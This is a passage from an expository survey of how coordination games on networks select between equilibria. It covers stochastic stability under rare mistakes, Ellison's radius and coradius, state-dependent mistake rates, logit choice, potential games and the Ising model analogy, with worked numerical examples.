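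In all these models everybody has the same payoffs. In *Random utility coordination games on networks*, Pęski (2025) lets the critical share vary from person to person, as it would for something like wearing a mask. In his simulations 30 per cent of people always choose A, 30 per cent always choose B, and the other 40 per cent choose A if enough of their neighbours do. If everybody responds to the whole population, there are two stable outcomes, with 30 or 70 per cent choosing A.

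Pęski's generalisation of risk dominance picks between the two outcomes by comparing areas under the distribution of critical shares. Here the choice depends on whether the critical share of the 40 per cent who go along with others is below 1/2. He ran the model on two networks of about 60,000 people with about 120 neighbours each. When neighbours were drawn at random, both outcomes remained possible. On a grid with 11 × 11 neighbourhoods and a critical share of 0.4, as in the running example, about 70 per cent of people played A even in the equilibrium with the fewest A-players. With a critical share of 0.55, most runs had about 30 per cent playing A in every equilibrium.

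This result requires a grid with at least two dimensions. When people's preferences differ, chance will somewhere produce a cluster of neighbours who all prefer B, and on a line such a cluster can stop the front for good. Pęski shows that on a sufficiently large grid with wide neighbourhoods, the front gets past such clusters.

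## Stochastic stability: selection by rare mistakes

When players occasionally make mistakes, a population keeps moving between configurations, but it can spend far more time in some than in others. In 1990 Dean Foster and Peyton Young called a configuration stochastically stable if the share of time spent in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become extremely rare.

### The definition

When the number of players is fixed and each revising player makes a mistake with probability ε, the next configuration depends only on the present one and on chance, so the process is a Markov chain. Because mistakes can turn any configuration into any other, the chain has a single invariant distribution, which gives the share of time the population spends at each configuration in the long run, wherever it started. A configuration is stochastically stable if its share tends to a number above zero as ε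 shrinks to zero with the population size still fixed, and uniquely so if its share tends to one.

The case of three players who are all neighbours of one another is small enough to solve exactly. In the running example, a player with two neighbours does best with A if at least one of them plays it. Suppose that one randomly chosen player revises in each period. From all-B, the population moves only when that player errs. Once one player has switched to A, the other two both do best by switching too, so the population is twice as likely to move to two A-players as to return to none. From two A-players, it eventually reaches three unless somebody errs. The ratio of time at all-A to time at all-B is exactly (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 1/10, the population spends 67.5 per cent of its time at all-A and 7.5 per cent at all-B. With ε = 1/100, the shares are about 96 and 1 per cent. All-A is therefore uniquely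 stochastically stable.

### Trees, radius and coradius

Most lattices have far too many configurations for an exact calculation. Kandori's group and Young instead used a method that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had developed for systems under small random shocks.

A rooted tree has one configuration as its root and one arrow out of every other configuration, so that following the arrows from anywhere leads to the root. The resistance of an arrow is the number of mistakes its move requires, which is zero if best response alone can make the move, and the resistance of a tree is the sum over its arrows. A configuration's long-run share of time is proportional to the sum, over all trees rooted at it, of the product of the probabilities of each tree's moves. When ε is tiny, the trees with the lowest resistance contribute almost all of this sum. The stochastically stable configurations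 are therefore the roots of the trees with the lowest resistance overall.

In the three-player case, the arrows can only run along a line, from no A-players to three and back. The tree rooted at all-A requires one mistake, to leave all-B. The tree rooted at all-B requires two, because two players must err before best response leads the population to all-B. Each additional mistake a tree requires multiplies the share of time spent at its root by roughly ε, which agrees with the exact ratio.

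The number of trees grows very quickly with the number of Nash configurations. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, replaced the trees with two numbers, the radius and the coradius. A convention's basin of attraction consists of all configurations from which best response is certain to lead back to it. Its radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population from the convention out of this basin. Its coradius is the smallest number of mistakes that is enough to reach it from every other starting point. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the convention takes more mistakes to leave than to reach from anywhere else, and it is the long-run outcome.

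The coradius overstates the difficulty of reaching an equilibrium when play can settle at intermediate states along the way. Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's illustration of a mouse that needs two mutations to become a bat. If the first gives it a flap of skin and it can survive with the flap, the second can come much later, and the change happens far sooner than if both had to occur at once. The modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate state from the total number of mistakes along a path. An equilibrium is selected if its radius exceeds its modified coradius.

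The test is sometimes inconclusive, because a convention can be stochastically stable without passing it. *A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* uses the trees again to derive a necessary and sufficient condition for stochastic stability.

### Everyone with everyone

In the benchmark model of Kandori and colleagues, every player interacts with every other. With 101 players, each has 100 opponents and is willing to play A when at least 40 of them do. Suppose 40 players in an all-B population switch to A by mistake at the same time. The remaining B-players are now indifferent, and as soon as one of them moves to A, the other B-players strictly prefer A. By the same reasoning, leaving all-A takes 60 mistakes. The radius of all-A is therefore 60 and its coradius is 40, and because the radius is larger, all-A is stochastically stable.

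In general, about 2/5 of the population must make mistakes at the same time to reach all-A, and about 3/5 to leave it. Apart from constant factors, the 101 players spend ε⁻²⁰ times as long at all-A as at all-B, or 10⁴⁰ times as long when ε = 1/100. The prediction is therefore very sharp, but a population that starts at all-B has to wait an extremely long time for 40 simultaneous mistakes.

### The circle

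Ellison placed the players on a circle, each with k neighbours on each side. The only rest points are all-A and all-B. In any other state, an A-player stands next to a B-player somewhere. Apart from each other, the two have the same neighbours except for one each at the far end. The B-player has the A-player as a neighbour, so it has at least as many A-neighbours as the A-player does, even if the A-player's far neighbour plays A and the B-player's plays B. So if the A-player is content to play A, the B-player is at least willing to switch.

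It takes at most k mistakes to reach all-A. If k adjacent players switch to A by mistake, the B-player just outside each end of this run has only A-neighbours on one side and wants to switch. If these two revise before anyone in the run does, the run expands to k + 2 players. From then on, each member has at least k A-neighbours, and the run can only grow.

Leaving all-A is much harder. Any run of k + 1 adjacent A-players can keep playing A and spread it back around the circle, because each of them has k A-neighbours inside the run. At least one player in every stretch of k + 1 must therefore make a mistake, which requires at least N/(k + 1) mistakes in a population of N.

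With 101 players and two neighbours on each side, two mistakes are enough to establish A, and at least 34 are needed to dislodge it. Weidenholzer states Ellison's result for populations larger than (k + 1)², where k is the number of neighbours on each side, so with 101 players it covers k up to nine. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since A is also selected when everyone interacts with everyone.

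The number of mistakes needed to establish A on the circle does not depend on N, whereas in the fully mixed population it grows in proportion to N. Local interaction selects the same equilibrium here, but a few mistakes close together are enough to start the transition.

### The torus

On the four-neighbour torus, A cannot spread from a finite group by best response alone, so this case needs a different proof. Rectangles of A-players at least two wide and at least three steps apart stay unchanged under best response, so a large torus has many steady states besides all-A and all-B.

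In any resting state that contains both strategies, A can gain ground after a single mistake. Suppose a B-player who borders an A-player switches to A by mistake. The original A-player has at least two other A-neighbours, so at least one of them is next to it along the border. The B-player across the border from that neighbour now has two A-neighbours, that neighbour and the player who erred, so he switches too. The two new A-players keep each other playing A, and the row fills with A-players.

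All-B is a little harder to leave, because a lone A-player converts nobody. Two mistakes are enough if they create two A-players who touch diagonally. The two B-players who complete the square then each have two A-neighbours, and if they revise first, they switch to A and form a stable 2 × 2 block.

Leaving all-A takes at least as many mistakes as there are players along the shorter side of the torus. With fewer, at least one full row and one full column contain no mistakes. Everyone in that row and column has at least two neighbours playing A, so they all keep playing A, and A spreads back out from where the row and column cross.

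We can now use the tree method to determine which resting places are selected. Let M be the number of resting places that contain both strategies, and L the length of the shorter side.

- A tree rooted at all-A needs two mistakes to leave all-B and one to leave each mixed resting place, so its cost is M + 2.
- A tree rooted at all-B needs at least L mistakes to leave all-A and at least one for each mixed resting place, so it costs at least M + L.
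- A tree rooted at a mixed resting place must leave both all-A and all-B, and costs at least M + L + 1.

All-A is the unique long-run outcome whenever L is greater than 2, which is exactly the condition Ellison gives for the torus.

His own proof uses the modified coradius. The path from all-B begins with two mistakes and continues with one at a time. Each intermediate state where play settles has radius 1, which cancels the mistake needed to leave it, so the modified coradius is 2 however large the torus. A plain count of mistakes would grow with the torus. A 100 × 100 torus needs about a hundred, even if every mistake adds both a row and a column.

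### The argument for risk dominance and its premises

These results support a general argument:

1. Each player chooses between two strategies.
2. A revising player takes the best response to what the neighbours are playing at that moment.
3. All mistakes are equally likely, whoever makes them and whatever the others are playing.
4. Players keep the neighbours they have.
5. Mistakes are very rare, and the population has had time to reach its long-run behaviour.
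6. Therefore the population plays the risk-dominant strategy almost all the time.

Payoffs enter this argument only through the critical share, which fixes how many mistakes each transition needs.

The premise about mistakes matters even as ε goes to zero, because counting mistakes is a valid way to compare probabilities only if all mistakes are about equally improbable. Otherwise, forty unlikely mistakes can be less probable than sixty likelier ones.

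### Bergin and Lipman's objection

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the probability of a mistake depend on what the population is doing. In their example, a player loses 4 by leaving one convention and 6 by leaving the other. These losses are twice those in the running example, so the best responses are the same. Players at the payoff-dominant convention already earn the highest payoff in the game, so Bergin and Lipman see no reason why they should experiment as often as players at the other convention, who may hope to reach something better. They set the mistake rate to ε where A is the best response and to ε^α where B is. In a large population, any α above 3/2 reverses the prediction and selects the payoff-dominant convention.

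Weidenholzer illustrates the objection with 101 players. If B-players err at rate ε² while A-players still err at rate ε, the 40 mistakes that lead from all-B to all-A have a combined probability of order ε⁸⁰, while the 60 mistakes that lead back have a probability of order ε⁶⁰. The return to all-B is now more likely, so B is selected. He describes these A-players as erring twice as often, but with ε = 1/100 they err a hundred times as often. If they erred only twice as often, A would still be selected. Bergin and Lipman show that mistake rates that are constant multiples of each other select the same conventions as equal rates. A factor of 2 raised to a fixed power becomes negligible relative to powers of ε as ε shrinks.

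In the three-player example with an exponent of 2, the population spends half its time at each convention as ε shrinks, because leaving all-B takes one mistake at rate ε² and leaving all-A takes two mistakes at rate ε. With an exponent of 3, it spends nearly all its time at all-B.

Bergin and Lipman's theorem extends the example to any finite population, any revision rule, and any account of what players do when they err. If mistake rates may differ between configurations, every long-run pattern that is possible without mistakes is also the limit of a process with vanishing mistakes. The proof divides a tiny total of mistake rates among the resting places. Lowering the rate at one of them keeps the population there longer, and a fixed-point argument shows that for any desired split of time among them, some division of the total produces it. On a four-neighbour torus, suitable rates could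 make a single 2 × 2 block of A-players surrounded by B-players the long-run outcome.

This does not show that B is the better prediction. It shows that a prediction requires some account of why people err, and Bergin and Lipman list several that point in different directions:

- People may experiment less when they are satisfied or experienced.
- They may miscalculate more in complicated situations.
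- They may avoid costly mistakes more carefully than cheap ones.
- Mistakes may be pure noise, in which case equal rates are reasonable.

### Which kinds of mistakes preserve the result

*How Noise Matters* (Blume, 1994) studies the many cases between equal and arbitrary mistake rates, for populations where everyone interacts with everyone. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is a function g of A's payoff advantage, multiplied by a number that grows as the noise shrinks. Uniform mistakes correspond to a g that jumps from −1 to 1 when the advantage changes sign, and the logit rule corresponds to a g equal to the advantage.

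Blume's symmetry condition is g(−x) = −g(x). Under this condition, a player who would lose 2 by choosing wrongly is equally likely to make that mistake whether the wrong choice is A or B. The risk-dominant strategy wins in a large population under every symmetric rule. For every other rule, there is some coordination game in which that strategy loses.

The running example shows why. When a share x of the others play A, A's payoff advantage is 5x − 2, which runs from −2 at all-B to 3 at all-A. Which convention wins depends on the sum of g over this range. With a symmetric g, the stretches from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2 cancel, and the remaining stretch from 2 to 3 favours A. In the 101-player case with B-players erring at rate ε², g is −2 where the advantage is negative and 1 where it is positive, so the sum is −4 + 3 = −1 and B wins.

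Two further results show that equilibrium selection in this setting does not change if A-players and B-players revise at different speeds, or if each person follows a different noisy rule, as long as all the rules are symmetric.

But a plausible source of error can also break the symmetry. In another of Blume's examples, players know one strategy's payoff exactly and observe the other's with an error that is zero on average. In the running example, suppose players wildly overrate B with probability ε and wildly underrate it with probability εⁿ, and otherwise make small errors that keep the average at zero. If n is larger than 3/2, B is selected because the errors are skewed, even though players are equally content at both conventions.

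Symmetry is also not enough when payoffs are not linear in the number of users. Suppose joining a communication network brings −2 if nobody else has joined and 5 if everybody has, and the benefit grows with the square of the share who have joined. Joining is worthwhile only when more than 53 per cent are members, so uniform mistakes select staying out. The logit rule selects joining, because the large advantages near full membership outweigh the small disadvantages at low membership.

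Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, shows that such disagreement is impossible exactly when, for every margin, one strategy's payoff is ahead by at least that margin over a larger range of population shares than the other's. In the running example, A is ahead by a margin m over a range of (3 − m)/5 and B over a range of (2 − m)/5, so A meets this condition. The risk-dominant strategy also meets it whenever players meet opponents at random. Sandholm also shows that the result under these rules is the same whether mistakes vanish before or after the population becomes large, although the order can matter when players imitate.

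### Satisfaction or losses

Whether real mistakes favour A or B in the running example depends on what makes people more careful. They make fewer mistakes at all-B, where everyone gets 4 instead of 3, if higher earnings make them careful, but fewer at all-A if they care more about how much a mistake lowers their payoff, which is 3 at all-A and 2 at all-B.

Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, take the second view. Their players can lower their mistake rate at a cost, which they weigh against the payoff they stand to lose. Players then take more care at the risk-dominant convention, so the risk-dominance result still holds. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes this result to the players' attention to payoff losses rather than to the cost of control.

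Satisfaction can overturn risk dominance only if it affects the order of magnitude of the mistake rate, with an exponent above 3/2 in the running example, and only if this effect outweighs the greater care people take when more is at stake. Bergin and Lipman show that this is possible, but their argument does not show that it is common.

### Why local interaction makes the result sturdier

All of this assumes that everyone interacts with everyone. In *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi show that in local interaction games, for any given pattern of mistake rates, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only long-run outcome once the population is large enough.

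On the circle, if B-players err at rate ε², the k mistakes that establish A count as 2k, while removing A still takes at least N/(k + 1) mistakes. The first number is fixed and the second grows with N, so A is selected once N is larger than 2k(k + 1). In the fully mixed population, both numbers grow in proportion to N, so adding players never changes which is larger.

On the torus, when B-players err at rate ε², a 2 × 2 block of A-players is easier to destroy than to enlarge, because a single mistake inside the block can destroy it, while a mistake outside counts as two. The same is true of a 3 × 3 block. From 4 × 4 onwards, no single mistake inside can shrink the block, and enlarging it is no harder than shrinking it. Ellison's method then gives a modified coradius of 6 instead of 2, and A is still selected if both sides of the torus are longer than six.

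The table below compares the resistance to reaching all-A with the resistance to leaving it. A mistake at rate ε adds 1 to the resistance, and a mistake at rate ε² adds 2. For the torus, the resistance to reaching all-A is the modified coradius.

| Population | Reaching all-A, equal rates | Reaching all-A, B-players err at ε² | Leaving all-A | Winner with unequal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 players, everyone with everyone | 40 | 80 | 60 | B |
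| Circle of 101, one neighbour on each side | 1 | 2 | at least 51 | A |
| Circle of 101, two neighbours on each side | 2 | 4 | at least 34 | A |
| 10 × 10 torus, four neighbours | 2 | 6 | at least 10 | A |

The reply holds only when the pattern of mistakes is fixed before the population size is chosen. If the population is fixed first, Bergin and Lipman's theorem applies and any outcome can still arise under some pattern of mistakes, so the two results are consistent. On a circle of 101 players, each with two neighbours on each side, the guarantee for A fails only if B-players err at a rate of about ε¹⁷ or less, which is possible in theory but hard to justify.

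Wider neighbourhoods give less protection. With seven neighbours on each side, 101 players are too few for the simple count to guarantee A when B-players err at rate ε², because the threshold is 2 × 7 × 8 = 112.

The reply also assumes that mistake rates do not change as the population grows. If people experimented less as their convention gained users, the exponent could rise with N and B could survive. This would be an odd assumption on a lattice, because players respond only to a few neighbours. It is more natural where players can see how popular each strategy is overall.

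### Any network

The circle and the torus need separate proofs, and for years nobody knew whether the risk-dominant strategy was stochastically stable on every network under uniform mistakes. Pęski (2010), in *Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics*, proved that it is. His generalised risk dominance covers games with many players and many strategies, and a strategy that is risk-dominant in every encounter between neighbours is also generalised risk-dominant in the game played by the whole network.

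The proof uses a comparison that Newton (2018) explains simply in *Building Stable Conventions*. It pairs configurations on the same network such that everyone who plays B in the first plays A in the second. If, in every such pair, a switch to B in the first is never more likely than the mirror-image switch to A in the second, the process favours A and all-A is stochastically stable.

The running example meets the condition. An A-player switches to B without a mistake only if at least three fifths of the neighbours play B. In the mirrored configuration, the player in the same position has at least three fifths of A-neighbours, and needs only two fifths to switch to A. So every move towards B that needs no mistake has a mirror image towards A that also needs none. When between two and three fifths of the neighbours play the other strategy, only the move towards A can happen without a mistake.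 Mistakes are equally likely in both directions. This would no longer hold if B-players erred at rate ε², because a mistake towards B could then be more likely than its mirror image.

All-A need not be the only stochastically stable configuration. Consider a star, in which every outer player's only neighbour is the hub. If the hub errs, every outer player who revises copies it, so a single mistake can overturn either convention, and both are stochastically stable. After the hub switches to A by mistake, A takes over if two fifths of the outer players follow before the hub reconsiders. A mistaken switch to B needs three fifths. With many outer players, and everyone revising at the same average rate, a mistaken switch to A succeeds with probability 3/5 and a mistaken switch to B with probability 2/5. The population therefore spends about 60 per cent of its time at all-A and 40 per cent at all-B,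 however rare mistakes become. Pęski gives a simple condition on the network that rules out having more than one stochastically stable convention.

Newton uses the comparison to relax the assumptions about behaviour. If every player's rule favours A in this sense, so does the process as a whole, even when players follow different rules, a player switches between rules, or several players revise at once. For example, some players may make uniform mistakes while others follow the logit rule. Nax and Newton (2022) show that risk-dominant strategies are also selected when players reason several steps ahead about what others will do.

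### Players who like or dislike risk

A player's attitude to risk changes the best response as well as the chance of departing from it. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* studies this in a non-spatial model where each player meets an opponent drawn at random from the whole population. A player with risk parameter β values an uncertain payoff R at (1/β) ln E[e^(βR)], where E is the expected value. This approaches the ordinary expected payoff as β approaches zero. A positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs and a negative β to low ones.

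In the running example, the critical share then becomes

q(β) = (e^(4β) − e^(2β)) / (e^(4β) − e^(2β) + e^(3β) − 1).

The critical share is about 0.11 at β = −1, 2/5 at β = 0 and about 0.71 at β = 1. It reaches 1/2 at β ≈ 0.28. For players more risk-seeking than that, B is the better reply to an evenly divided population, and reaching all-B takes fewer mistakes than leaving it. A modest taste for risk is therefore enough to change the prediction from all-A to all-B. At β = 0.28, a player values an even chance of 0 or 4 at a little over 2.5, while a risk-neutral player values it at 2.

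Payoff levels now matter in a way they did not before. For risk-neutral players, the critical share is the same in the version of the game that pays 3 for common A, 2 for common B and 0 for a mismatch. But in that version, coordinating on A pays more and A's minimum payoff is no lower than B's, so A is selected whatever the players' attitude to risk.

This effect does not arise in the lattice models above. Their players face no gamble, because they know what their neighbours are playing and receive a payoff from each of them. If each player instead met one randomly chosen neighbour, the formula would apply to the neighbourhood. For β above 0.28, A's critical share would then exceed 1/2, and by Morris's bound A could not spread from a finite group on any lattice.

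Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, mix two attitudes to risk in one population, again with opponents drawn from the whole population. In their example, two players who both choose B get 4 each, and two who both choose A get 2 each. In a mismatch, the A-player gets 3 and the B-player gets 0. Thirty per cent of the players are strongly risk-seeking and want to play B as soon as 2 per cent of the population does. The others are risk-averse and want to play B only if about 88 per cent do. It is then an equilibrium for the risk-seekers to play B and everyone else to play A.

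Ellison's test shows that the split is also the long-run outcome. About 2 per cent of the population must err to move from all-A to the split, and about 12 per cent to move there from all-B, but about 28 per cent must err to leave it. The average payoff at the split is 1.97, less than at either uniform convention. Mohammadi and colleagues also ask how a planner could bring about all-B by making some players more risk-seeking. Enough players must change, and each must change by enough. Exceeding one requirement cannot make up for falling short of the other.

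## Payoff-dependent mistakes, the potential and the Ising model

On the four-neighbour grid, a player surrounded by A-players loses 12 by playing B, and a player with two neighbours of each kind loses 2. Uniform mistakes make both errors equally likely. Under the logit rule, the error that loses 12 is much rarer. The long-run behaviour is also easier to calculate, because an explicit formula gives the share of time the population spends in each configuration. Physicists have long used the same formula to describe magnets.

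### The logit rule

Suppose a revising player would earn u(A) by playing A against the neighbours' present choices and u(B) by playing B. With noise level T, the player chooses A with probability

e^(u(A)/T) / (e^(u(A)/T) + e^(u(B)/T)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/T)).

Only the difference between the two payoffs matters. When k of a player's four neighbours play A, A's payoff advantage in the running example is 3k − 2(4 − k) = 5k − 8.

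| A-neighbours | A's advantage | Chance of A, T = 1 | Chance of A, T = 2 | Chance of A, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.99999 | 0.998 | 0.92 |

The rule approaches best response as T falls to zero and a fair coin toss as T grows. The noise level T has the same units as the payoffs, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving T. Many papers write β for 1/T and call it the player's rationality.

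Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces this way of modelling choice to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and lists three reasons for it: people experiment, their preferences fluctuate, and their reasoning has limits that the model leaves out. If fluctuating preferences are modelled as random shocks to each strategy's payoff, drawn from an extreme-value distribution, and the player chooses the strategy with the higher total, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, interpret T as a measure of how widely these shocks vary.

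Making mistakes less likely when they lose more payoff can change which equilibrium is selected. With uniform mistakes, a large mixed population in the running example selected B once the risk parameter exceeded about 0.28. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* also covers logit choice, where a greater taste for risk again moves the population towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but the switch to B comes at about 0.42. Between the two values, B is the better reply over more than half of the possible population shares, but A's lead where it is ahead is larger than B's, and logit choice depends on the size of the lead.

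### One function for every player

The version of the running example that pays 3 for common A, 2 for common B and 0 for a mismatch gives A the same advantage over B as the original. In this version, the two members of a pair always earn the same amount. The potential of a configuration is the sum of this shared payoff over all neighbouring pairs, counting each pair once.

When one player switches, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. A player with k A-neighbours out of four contributes 3k to the potential by playing A and 2(4 − k) by playing B. The difference is 5k − 8, which matches the payoff advantage in the table above.

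The construction works for every symmetric game with two strategies. Let a be the payoff for common A, b for playing A against B, c for playing B against A, and d for common B. Subtracting c from both payoffs against an A-player and b from both payoffs against a B-player gives a potential of a − c for common A, d − b for common B and 0 for either mismatch. The first two values are the losses from deserting each convention, so an equilibrium is risk-dominant exactly when its potential is larger, as Miękisz (2019) observes in *Long-run behavior of games with many players*. Games with three or more strategies may have no potential.

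*Phase Transitions in Evolutionary Potential Games* (Király, 2019) describes a test by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley for whether a given game has a potential. Two players take turns switching strategies until both are back where they started, which takes four moves. A potential exists if and only if the switchers' gains and losses sum to zero over every such loop. In the running example, suppose both players start on B. The first switches to A and loses 2, then the second follows and gains 3. The first returns to B and loses 3, then the second does the same and gains 2, so the total is zero.

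The potential says nothing about how well off the players are:

| Pair | Total payoff of the two players | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 6 | 3 |
| B and B | 8 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 |

A B-player earns more when the neighbour also plays B, but cannot control the neighbour's choice. The potential reflects only how a player's payoff changes when that player switches strategy.

Monderer and Shapley also showed that a configuration is a Nash configuration exactly when no single switch raises the potential. For example, a 2 × 2 block of A-players on a large torus of B-players has four A-A pairs, worth 12, in place of twelve B-B pairs, worth 24, so the potential is 12 lower than at all-B. If a player in the block switches to B, the potential falls by another 2, and if a neighbour of the block switches to A, it falls by another 3. The configuration is therefore a local maximum of the potential,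 although all-B and all-A both have higher potential.

*Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization* (2025) proves that a uniform configuration always has the highest potential, even if some links matter more than others. Its claim that only uniform configurations can be Nash equilibria does not follow, and the 2 × 2 block is a counterexample.

### The Gibbs distribution

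Suppose one randomly chosen player revises in each period and follows the logit rule. In the long run, the share of time the population spends in configuration X is proportional to

e^(Φ(X)/T),

where Φ(X) is the potential of X. Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution.

The proof compares the traffic in the two directions between any two configurations. Let X and Y differ only in what one player does. The chance of going from X to Y is the chance 1/N that this player revises, times the logit probability of the choice made in Y. The chance of going back is 1/N times the logit probability of the choice made in X. The neighbours are the same in both cases, so the two logit probabilities have the same denominator, and their ratio is

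e^((payoff in Y − payoff in X)/T) = e^((Φ(Y) − Φ(X))/T).

If the population is in each configuration X with probability proportional to e^(Φ(X)/T), it therefore moves from X to Y exactly as often as from Y to X, for every pair of configurations. This property, called detailed balance, makes the distribution invariant. As with uniform mistakes, it is the only invariant distribution.

As an example of the formula, suppose three players are all neighbours of one another. All-A has a potential of 9 and all-B has 6. Each of the three configurations with two A-players has 3, and each of the three with one A-player has 2. With T = 1 the weights are e⁹, e⁶, 3e³ and 3e², so the population spends about 94 per cent of its time at all-A and 5 per cent at all-B. With T = 2 the shares are 68 and 15 per cent.

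The ratio of time at all-A to time at all-B is e^(3/T) here. A 10 × 10 torus with four neighbours per player has 200 neighbouring pairs, so the ratio is e^(200/T). As T falls to zero, the share of time the population spends where the potential is highest approaches one. No pair can contribute more than 3 to the potential, and every pair contributes 3 only at all-A, so all-A is uniquely stochastically stable, although everyone would earn more at all-B. This argument does not require constructing trees or counting mistakes.

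It also holds on any connected network. On the star network, where one mistake by the hub could overturn either convention, the population spent about 40 per cent of the time at all-B when mistakes were uniform. Under the logit rule, the hub loses payoff with every outer player when it makes a mistake. With n outer players, the population spends e^(n/T) times as long at all-A as at all-B.

### Players as spins

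The Ising model is a physicist's model of a magnet. Each site of a lattice has a spin, which points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, and the strength of this tendency is called the coupling. An external magnetic field may also favour one direction. Writing A as +1 and B as −1 turns the game into this model.

Konno and Ioannides write the payoff of a player with spin S against a neighbour with spin S′ as

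x·S·S′ + y·S + z·S′ + w.

In the running example x = 1.25, y = 0.25, z = −0.75 and w = 2.25. For two A-players this gives 1.25 + 0.25 − 0.75 + 2.25 = 3, and for two B-players it gives 1.25 − 0.25 + 0.75 + 2.25 = 4. The coupling is x, and y is the part of the payoff that depends only on the player's own choice. It enters once for each neighbour, so with four neighbours the field is 4 × 0.25 = 1. (Konno and Ioannides count it once per player in their solution, which halves the field on a circle.)

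The term with z, which depends only on the neighbour's choice, explains why the payoff-dominant strategy loses. Because z is negative, the term adds 0.75 to a player's payoff when the neighbour plays B and subtracts 0.75 when the neighbour plays A. This is the only reason both playing B gives a higher payoff than both playing A. The term cancels when a player compares A with B, so it appears in neither the logit formula nor the potential. Risk dominance depends on the sign of y, and payoff dominance on the sign of y + z.

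For the same reason, the payoffs themselves cannot serve as energies. *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (2025), a review, describes work that links the four entries of a payoff matrix to the energies of two neighbouring spins. If each pair's energy were minus its total payoff, the field in the running example would point towards B and the model would predict the wrong equilibrium, whereas the potential gives the right one.

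### Why a line and a grid differ

In a finite population, the Gibbs distribution is the only long-run distribution for each T. On an infinite lattice the potential is infinite, so the formula does not apply directly. The long-run states are the distributions in which every player's choice follows the logit rule given the neighbours' choices, and there can be more than one. To test for this, we can fix everyone outside a large region to play A and find the probability that the player in the middle plays A, then repeat this with everyone outside playing B. If the two probabilities stay different as the region grows, there is more than one long-run state.

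In a game with equal risk, the critical share is 1/2. If matching pays 2.5 on either strategy and a mismatch pays 0, the coupling is again 1.25 and the field is zero. On a line, a run of B-players within a population of A-players has two borders, each of which lowers the potential by 2.5. This reduction doesn't depend on the run's length, so a run of a million B-players is as likely to start at a given place as a single B-player. Borders therefore occur at a small frequency all along the line, and the choices of players far from the ends don't depend on what happens at the ends. Two neighbours differ with probability 1/(1 + e^(2.5/T)), so runs average about 13 players at T = 1 and about 150 at T = 0.5. The runs become very long as the noise falls, but there is only one long-run state, with A and B equally common.

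On the square grid, the border of an island of B-players grows with the island's size. An L × L island has 4L mismatched pairs and lowers the potential by 10L. Larger islands come in many more shapes, but the physicist Rudolf Peierls showed in 1936 that they are still rare when the noise is low. There are at most ℓ × 3^ℓ closed borders of length ℓ around a given player, and each has a probability of at most e^(−2.5ℓ/T). At T = 1, these bounds add up to less than 0.02 over all possible lengths. So if everyone at the edge plays A, the player in the middle plays B less than 2 per cent of the time, however far away the edge is. The same holds with A and B exchanged, so there are two long-run states.

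Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 shows that they merge when the noise is 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27, times the coupling. For a coupling of 1.25, the critical noise is about 2.84. The table gives the share of players using the majority strategy.

| Noise level T | Share on the majority strategy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99% |
| 2.5 | 96% |
| 2.75 | 89% |
| 2.84 and above | 50% |

The collapse is sudden, and individual players are still quite careful when it happens. At the critical noise, a player whose four neighbours agree goes against them only about 3 per cent of the time, and a player with three neighbours on one side joins the fourth about 15 per cent of the time.

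With a non-zero field, as in the running example, an infinite grid has exactly one long-run state at every noise level, with A in the majority, even if everybody starts with B. An L × L square of A-players in a population of B-players changes the potential by 2L² − 10L, where the first term is the field's effect on everyone in the square and the second is the loss along its border. A large enough square therefore raises the potential, so no state with B in the majority can last. How large a square must be before it tends to grow determines how long the change to A takes. In Király's simulations and approximations of coordination games with additional neutral strategies, a payoff that favours one of the two coordinated strategies likewise always smooths out a continuous transition.

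On the line, the running example can be solved exactly. The share of A-players is

½ [1 + sinh(h/T) / √(sinh²(h/T) + e^(−4x/T))],

with a coupling x of 1.25 and, for two neighbours, a field h of 0.5. This is 58 per cent at T = 5, 83 per cent at T = 2 and 99.4 per cent at T = 1.

Many studies use the mean-field approximation, which replaces the neighbours' choices with the population average. At T = 1 it gives a second stable state, in which 98 per cent of players choose B. This would be a reasonable prediction for a very large population in which everyone responds to everyone else. Konno and Ioannides point out that the approximation works poorly in one dimension, where a player has only two neighbours and a few adjacent A-players are enough to start the spread of A.

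### What Blume proved

Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, brought the logit rule and Gibbs distributions into the study of games on lattices. He examined best response and random choice, and partly described the long-run distributions. For rules close to best response, he related long-run behaviour to equilibrium selection in symmetric coordination games with two and with n strategies. With two strategies, the population concentrates on the risk-dominant one as the noise vanishes.

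In his follow-up paper on best response, Blume added that the results still hold if the noise dies away slowly enough, but not if it disappears quickly, because the population can then get stuck. He also cautioned that with constant noise, a finite population does not settle down. It keeps returning to configurations in which nearly everybody plays B, though it spends little time in them.

### Noise that stays

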